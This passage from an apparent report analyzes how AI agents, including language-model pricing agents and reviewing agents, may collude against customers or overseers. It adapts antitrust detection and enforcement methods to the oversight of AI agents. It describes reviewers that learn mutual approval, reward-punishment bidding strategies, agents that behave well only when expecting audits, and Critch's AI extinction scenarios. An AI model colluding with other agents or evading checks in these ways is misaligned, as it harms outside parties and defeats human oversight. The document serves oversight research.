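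Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. Some researchers worry that very capable AI systems would collude against the people who use them to check each other's work. Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder to establish as the systems become more diverse, and that developers control that diversity. He has in mind "oracles", systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from this part of the report, examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence. If developers can create those conditions, they can use such systems to work on AI safety without trusting any one of them.

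The pricing evidence supports part of this argument, since agents with different goals or data coordinated less. But buying models from several providers might not be enough to prevent coordination. The argument is also stronger for large collections of systems than for pairs. Some researchers who accept it for large collections still expect two very capable systems to collude when they face each other without constraints, as they might in a debate meant to help a human judge find the truth.

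In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) worries about harm that requires no collusion. The post tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single human or machine causes it. In one, automated companies trade with each other in a "production web" that gradually stops needing anything from the companies outside it. Critch attributes these outcomes to robust agent-agnostic processes, which, like wars and economies, are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts".

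Such a process would easily pass the replacement test, because any company that dropped out would make room for another. Surviving the loss of a member is therefore poor evidence of a shared goal. Overseers also can't assume a group of agents is safe because it has no common objective. In Critch's stories, competitive pressure drives the process, and the companies would be better off if they could coordinate. In pricing, by contrast, customers benefit from competition and lose from coordination.

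Critics of the production web ask where it goes wrong if each company serves its shareholders. They argue that an automated company that did so would still trade and produce efficiently, and that it is unclear when it would start to use its resources against them. The pricing research partly answers this objection. In Hansen and colleagues' market, each firm's software did what its owner wanted and both owners profited, but customers paid higher prices. Software that serves its owner can therefore still harm other people. However, high prices are much less serious than extinction, and pricing games do not show how one would lead to the other.

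### What markets supply

The strongest reason for caution about generalizing is that pricing games are unusually good places to learn to coordinate. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that Q-learning simulations tell us much even about real markets. Beyond markets, some of the conditions that the simulations and real markets have in common may be missing too:

- **A payoff that connects the agents.** Every seller's profit depends on every other seller's price, and it arrives as a number after each period. AI assistants that work for different people may have no such score, or their scores may not depend on each other.
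- **Repetition.** The same sellers meet hundreds or thousands of times. Many agents carry out a task once and keep no record of whom they dealt with.
- **Visible actions.** Sellers can usually see each other's prices. An agent that reviews another's code may never find out what a third reviewer decided.
- **Few players.** Most of the pricing experiments had between two and five sellers. Some deployments involve thousands of agents.

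If several of these conditions are missing, agents are unlikely to learn to reward and punish each other. But some deployments meet all of them, such as agents that bid against each other for computing time. A small team of agents at one company might also meet them if the agents check each other's work every day, keep notes and receive a score for approved work. A reviewer in such a team could learn that approving a colleague's work leads the colleague to approve the reviewer's work.

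Copies of the same model can coordinate even when they have nothing to gain from it and no earlier rounds to learn from. In Anthropic's programming exercise, agents all chose the same branch name under those conditions. If copies also tend to overlook the same errors, several can approve the same bad work on the first day.

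## Applying antitrust methods to the oversight of AI systems

Two reviewing agents that approve the same bad work may have learned to favor each other, or they may overlook the same errors. Competition authorities face a similar problem when two firms charge the same price, and some of their methods could help people oversee AI agents. Idowu and colleagues sort these methods into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose an AI equivalent for each. They describe their analysis as mainly conceptual and did not test the proposals.

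An overseer's options depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organization governs all the agents and can read every log and replace any agent. In the second, several organizations deploy agents under shared rules, such as on a shared marketplace, and each sees the inner workings of only its own agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, and a company may not even know who runs the agent it is dealing with.

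### What each method would need

| Antitrust method | What it uses in a market | What it would need elsewhere | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural screen | Number of sellers, how often they meet, what they can see | A list of which agents deal with each other and what each can observe | Simulated markets |
| Variance screen | Prices over time | Another action recorded as a number, such as bids or approval rates | Part of a detector in a simulated market |
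| Break test | The date a firm adopted pricing software | Dates of every deployment and update | German gas stations |
| Comparison with competition | The static Nash price, or regret | A measure of how the agents act when they can't influence each other | Simulated markets |
| Forced price cut | Control over one seller's price | A sandbox that runs all the agents, and a way to override one | Q-learning algorithms |
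| Change of partner | Trained algorithms that researchers can pair differently | Copies of each agent with its instructions and notes | Q-learning algorithms |
| Search for an agreement | Messages and documents | Logs that investigators can join across companies | Language-model agents in simulated markets |
| Fines | Profit | A score or payment that an outside body can reduce | Simulated markets |
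| Leniency | A firm that knows about the cartel and fears a fine | An agent or company that can recognize coordination and has something to lose | A proposed rule for pricing algorithms |
| Market design | Auction formats, rules on publishing prices | Control over which agents meet and what they learn about each other | Simulated markets |

*Own summary, drawing partly on Idowu and colleagues and Reid and colleagues.*

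Antitrust methods suit prices because each seller sets one price per period, and everyone agrees that higher prices hurt customers. An agent that reviews code produces text, so the overseer has to choose a number that coordination would change, such as the share of a colleague's work that the agent approves. A single number can miss coordination that takes another form, as when the agents in Lin and colleagues' study divided two products between them. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend recording all messages between agents, all their actions, and every time an agent reads or changes its stored notes.

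The overseer also needs to know how the agents would act independently. One way to find out is to remove the information they would need to coordinate. Suppose a reviewing agent approves 90 percent of another agent's changes when it can see the author's name, but only 70 percent of the same changes when it can't. The gap suggests favoritism, and the overseer can detect it without knowing the correct approval rate. But this test would not detect errors that both agents miss because they are copies of the same model, since they would miss those errors with or without names.

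Companies know when they deployed an AI agent, so adoption dates should be easier to get than they were in Germany, where Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns when each gas station had adopted pricing software. However, the provider may later update the underlying model, and an agent that keeps notes can change its behavior without any update. A useful record would include the model version, the instructions and the notes at each point in time.

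Joining records across companies is the hardest requirement. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system that links every agent to a responsible organization, and a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened. Companies have little reason to look for coordination that earns them money at their customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to require monitoring and data sharing.

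Competition law makes it harder for rival companies to pool live records of their bids, because they would be exchanging the kind of confidential data that RealPage may no longer use to calculate rents. An independent body would probably have to hold the records and keep them from the companies' agents.

### A hypothetical auction for computing time

In this invented example, four companies each use an agent to buy computing time. Every hour, a cloud provider auctions one large block of it, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A block is worth about $3.00 to each company on average, a little more in busy hours and less in quiet ones. Because the agents are buyers, coordination would lower the price at the provider's expense.

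The provider starts with a variance screen. When employees placed the bids, the winning bid averaged 2.90, with a coefficient of variation of 0.11. Since all four companies deployed agents, it has averaged 1.60, with a coefficient of 0.01. Bids that no longer follow demand are suspicious. But the agents may have moved flexible jobs from busy hours to quiet ones, which would make demand steadier. Steadier demand could explain the smaller variation, though probably not such a large drop in price.

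The companies deployed their agents at different times, so the provider can also test for a break at each deployment.

| Companies using an agent | Average winning bid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 1.60 |

*Invented example.*

If the agents only schedule jobs better, the price should fall a little with each deployment. If they coordinate, it should fall sharply only after the last deployment, because until then an employee who still places bids could outbid the agents every hour. The numbers are consistent with coordination and resemble the German results, where margins rose only once every station in a small market had adopted software. The provider should still check whether the fourth company needed less computing time that month. It should also monitor the market long enough to detect a delayed effect, since margins in Germany took about a year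 to start rising.

Next, the companies put copies of their agents, including the agents' notes, in a shared sandbox. At a common bid of 1.60, each agent wins a quarter of the auctions and gains an average of (3.00 − 1.60)/4, or 0.35, per hour. The testers then force one agent to bid 1.70 for an hour. It wins and gains 1.30, which is 0.95 more than its average at the common bid.

If the others don't react, the agent could have outbid them all along, which points to faulty learning. If they respond by bidding 2.90 and the forced agent matches them, it gains only 0.025 per hour, and three hours of this cost it slightly more than the extra 0.95. A rival bidding only to win the next block would bid 1.71, and bids would keep climbing. A jump to 2.90 followed by a return to 1.60 looks much more like a reward-punishment strategy.

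Finally, the testers rerun the auction with one agent replaced by a simple program that always bids 0.10 less than the block is worth. This program immediately brings the winning bid back to about 2.90, so the testers have to look at the other three agents' bids. If these rise toward 2.90, the agents can compete and had been holding back. If they stay at 1.60 and lose every auction, the agents have stopped adjusting, as many of Lee's Gemini and Claude firms did. Bids above 3.00 would lose money and suggest that the agents are trying to drive the new program out. The testers could also replace one agent's model with another provider's, keeping its instructions and notes, to see whether sharing a model had caused the low bids.

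These tests require four rivals to hand over software that contains their bidding plans. Reid and colleagues suggest that the rules of a shared environment should make joint testing compulsory. Without joint testing, a company can test its agent against imitations of its rivals' agents, but the result depends on how well it guesses what those agents are like.

### Why most flagged groups would be innocent

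Suppose an overseer screens 10,000 groups of agents, of which 1 percent are coordinating. The screen detects 80 percent of the coordinating groups and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Groups | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Independent | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

*Own calculation.*

Only 80 of the 575 flagged groups, or 14 percent, are coordinating. If coordination is ten times rarer, that share falls below 2 percent. Nobody knows how common coordination is. Reid and colleagues note that data on agent failures are scarce and that public databases mostly record harms that have already become public.

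A follow-up test helps if its errors differ from the screen's. Suppose the overseer tests all 575 flagged groups in a sandbox, with the same error rates as the screen but unrelated errors. The second test would flag 64 coordinating groups and about 25 independent ones, raising the share of true cases to 72 percent. But some innocent features, such as all the agents in a group running on the same model, could cause false alarms in both tests. If half of the 495 groups wrongly flagged by the screen have such a feature and are always flagged again, the share is only about 20 percent.

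This is a reason not to punish agents automatically. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a marketplace detects matching price increases and suspends the agents responsible. With the error rates above, that policy would suspend about six innocent groups for every guilty one. A supplier that raised its prices to several sellers could trigger a suspension. Idowu and colleagues propose a more gradual response: closer scrutiny after a weak signal, limits on communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when the evidence is strong. They also recommend some random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked.

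### Interventions that researchers have tested

In the two-product market where a written ban on collusion made almost no difference, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested outside enforcement. Their rules take the form of a "governance graph", a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, what moves it from one to another, and the consequences of each. A program that uses no language model checks the firms' output for four patterns:

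- both firms changing output in the same direction at once
- unusually small differences between the firms over several rounds
- high concentration in a product's market
- specialization by each firm in one product

When the program flags a firm, the firm gets a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and eventually a suspension. It can earn credits toward lower fines by returning to more competitive output.

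| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the highest score | 50% | 44% | 6% |

*Results from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with 90 runs in each condition.*

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 suspension requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

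The theory behind the fines is that they deter coordination if

p × S ≥ π(collusion) − π(competition)

where p is the chance that a firm is punished and S is the cost of the punishment. In Lin and colleagues' version of this market, dividing the products raises a firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, so the chance of a fine in each round would have to be at least 57 percent. With a fine of 75 percent, a chance of 26 percent would be enough. The agents don't need to accept the rule as long as breaking it costs them money.

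The experiment is good evidence that outside enforcement can change what agents do. But the program penalizes the same concentration and specialization that the score measures, so firms could lower their scores without customers paying less. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines account for part of that drop. The agents also read a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. The main comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the feedback.

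Garra separates instructions from incentives more cleanly. In the two-firm pricing market with DeepSeek-V3.1, some agents read a warning that the market was being monitored. Others faced a penalty, calculated by multiplying a firm's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection that rose with the market price. Nobody told these agents about the rule, and they saw only their profit after the penalty. In another condition, a third seller chose random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two firms.

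| Intervention | Average price, profit wording | Average price, undercutting wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

*Results from Garra, with seven runs in each condition.*

With the profit wording, the warning removed a little over half of the increase above the competitive price, and the penalty removed most of it. In later periods, the penalty took less than 5 percent of those agents' profit on average. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, as any competitor would. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar effect in France, where the three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered in 2012, and then launched cheap brands of their own. Garra calls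 the results exploratory because they come from a small number of runs with a single model.

To set the penalty, Garra had to calculate the competitive and joint-monopoly prices. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested a rule that needs neither. They simulated two platforms that each charge two groups of users, such as drivers and riders. When users strongly preferred a platform with many other users, Q-learning algorithms reached a Δ above 0.7. The researchers then added a penalty to the learning formula:

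penalty = ρ × (the platform's price − the average price), if its price is above average

The same calculation applies to the prices for each group of users. Δ fell to about 0.3 when the penalty ρ was 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the market. The algorithms reached the same Δ when users didn't care how many others joined. Stronger penalties could push profits below the competitive level, so a regulator would have to adjust ρ to each market.

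This rule makes it costly to lead a price increase, but it can't bring down a high price that the agents already share. If one platform charges 2.00 and the other 1.80, the average is 1.90 and the more expensive platform pays 0.10ρ. If both charge 2.00, neither pays anything. All of Lee's Claude firms opened at 2.50, for example, so none of them would have paid a penalty in the first period of a market with only Claude firms.

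A platform can also change which sellers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2020), using pairs of Q-learning sellers with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Under the simpler of their two rules, the platform shows customers only the cheapest seller. Prices fell by 7 or 8 percent, but customers lost the choice between two products. Consumer surplus fell by about 7 percent when the products were quite different and rose by 35 percent when they were close substitutes.

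The stronger rule also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller keeps the featured position as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. If the margin is 0.20 and two sellers both charge 1.90, one can win the position by cutting its price to 1.85. Its rival then has to charge less than 1.65 to take the customers back, so punishing the price cut becomes expensive. Johnson and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, no price above cost can last, however patient the sellers are. In the simulations, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 percent. The 2023 published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, again concludes that large gains may require rules that depend on past behavior and treat sellers unequally.

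This approach may work better than fines where nobody can calculate a competitive outcome, because the platform only has to compare the agents with each other. But it needs a platform that controls access and wants to stop the coordination. The cloud provider in the example would want to, since low bids cost it money. A marketplace that takes a share of sellers' revenue might not. Johnson and colleagues find that the effect on a platform's profit depends on how it charges sellers.

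Limiting what agents can see has less consistent effects. Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying information about competitors, reporting only averages, or changing agents' names so they can't form lasting partnerships. Coordination was weaker in Keppo and colleagues' experiments when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders became more competitive when they received more information after each auction. An overseer would have to test such a change on the agents in question before relying on it.

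### Leniency without fear of punishment

Leniency programs depend on cartel members knowing about the cartel and fearing a fine, and a Q-learning table does neither. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may have no internal representation of collusion to report.

However, incentives can work even when agents don't fear punishment. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that they had noticed the hidden penalty, yet their prices fell. An agent only has to respond to the profit it sees, so a leniency program for such agents would have to reward something they already do, such as cutting a price.

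Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023. The authority guarantees the first agent to undercut a collusive price that it will make up any revenue the agent loses if the others lower their prices to punish it.

Lee's four-firm market shows why this could work. An agent that undercuts the joint-monopoly price earns 0.355 once, then 0.0815 per period if its rivals return to the competitive price. If the authority paid it about 0.12 per period from then on, it would again receive the 0.201 per period it earned at the joint-monopoly price. It would gain 0.154 in the period it undercut and lose nothing afterward, so undercutting would be profitable at any discount factor. Since every agent has the same incentive, the high price should collapse before the authority pays anyone.

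The authority would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, because competitors normally respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Agents might also learn to stage price wars to collect the payments. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to undercut its rivals many times before the guarantee affected its behavior.

Language-model agents could at least write a report. But an agent might falsely accuse its rivals, or fail to recognize the risk, as ChatGPT did in Fish and colleagues' test. Idowu and colleagues also suggest separate "whistleblower" agents rewarded for detecting collusion. These agents would be a kind of screen, and would produce many false alarms for the same reason other screens do.

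Leniency makes more sense for companies, which keep the logs, can understand an offer of immunity and have money to lose. A marketplace could waive its penalty for the first seller to report that its agent has been coordinating with others, which would give sellers a reason to test their own agents. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that no jurisdiction has punished tacit collusion that independent learning algorithms reached on their own, so the marketplace would first have to prohibit it in its own rules to have a penalty to waive.

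### Similar behavior without coordination

All these methods can mistake similarity for coordination. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* concludes that joint price increases aren't evidence of collusion without further information, such as inside knowledge of the algorithm. Idowu and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems outside pricing, since agents with similar training data or designs may act alike without influencing each other. They add that in new applications, people may not know what competitive behavior should look like.

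Sandbox tests partly solve this problem because they provide the inside information. If agents act the same way whether or not they can observe each other, they are probably not coordinating through what they observe. If their behavior changes, that shows only that they influence each other. For example, a reviewing agent might approve more of another agent's work because that agent has a good record, so an overseer still has to check whether the approved work is good.

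If a blind spot shared by several copies of a model causes the problem, a fine for collusion probably would not fix it, but using a different reviewer might.

### Agents that change and companies that share responsibility

Fines and bans work only if the offender can't return under a new identity. A developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly and deploy it under a new name at almost no cost. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system, the first sanction is a warning that carries no fine, so a firm that could register a new agent after every warning would never pay one.

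The simplest solution is to attach an agent's record of bans, warnings and test results to the company that owns it, so that the record applies whatever version is running. This works where a shared identity system links agents to companies, as Reid and colleagues propose, but not on the open internet if owners can stay anonymous.

Deciding which company is responsible is harder. A coordinated outcome may depend on the developer of the model, the companies that wrote the instructions and the platform that chose what the agents could see. Reruns can show which parts mattered, but not how to divide the blame. In the computing example, replacing any one of the four agents with a competitive bidder restores the price of 2.90. Each company could therefore be called the cause of the entire drop, or could argue that its agent had no effect without the other three. Identifying the leader or the main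 beneficiary may not help either, since these were different firms in Lee's markets.

A practical rule would give each duty to whoever can carry it out. The platform sees every bid, so it can screen the bids for signs of collusion. Each company controls its own agent, so it can keep logs and supply a copy for testing. Only the model's developer can correct a tendency shared by all copies of the model. The rule doesn't settle who should pay for the harm, but under it a company can be at fault for failing to keep records even if nobody can trace the coordination to its agent.

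### Cooperation that people want

Sometimes people want agents to jointly limit their use of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance for an online service. Each agent gets more done by using the service freely, but when they all do so, they exhaust the allowance and all have to stop. Reid and colleagues also cite simulations in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery. In most rounds, the agents quickly depleted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available.

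If the agents learned to use less of a shared resource, their behavior would look a lot like collusion. Their use would be low and steady, and each might hold back because the others would retaliate if it took too much. A variance screen would flag them, and forcing one agent to take more would reveal the retaliation. But Reid and colleagues recommend quotas and graduated sanctions to protect shared resources, so an overseer may want to create this pattern.

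The important question about coordination between agents is whether it harms anyone else. Agents that preserve a shared allowance benefit all their users, but if they hold down bids for computing time, the cloud provider loses money. An overseer can't distinguish these cases by testing only the agents, and so also has to measure the effects on people outside the group.

Even that may not give a clear answer. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a firm that specializes in the product it makes more cheaply saves 10 per unit, which is efficient. But if both firms specialize completely, each product has only one seller. Coordination can also help a party that seems to lose from it. Zhao and Berman's study of Amazon suggests that when algorithms hold down advertising bids, prices can fall and sales rise, which benefits the platform as well as shoppers and sellers. An overseer needs rules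 that state in advance which kinds of cooperation are acceptable and whose losses count. Competition law has such rules for firms that sell to customers, but most other groups of AI agents do not yet have any.
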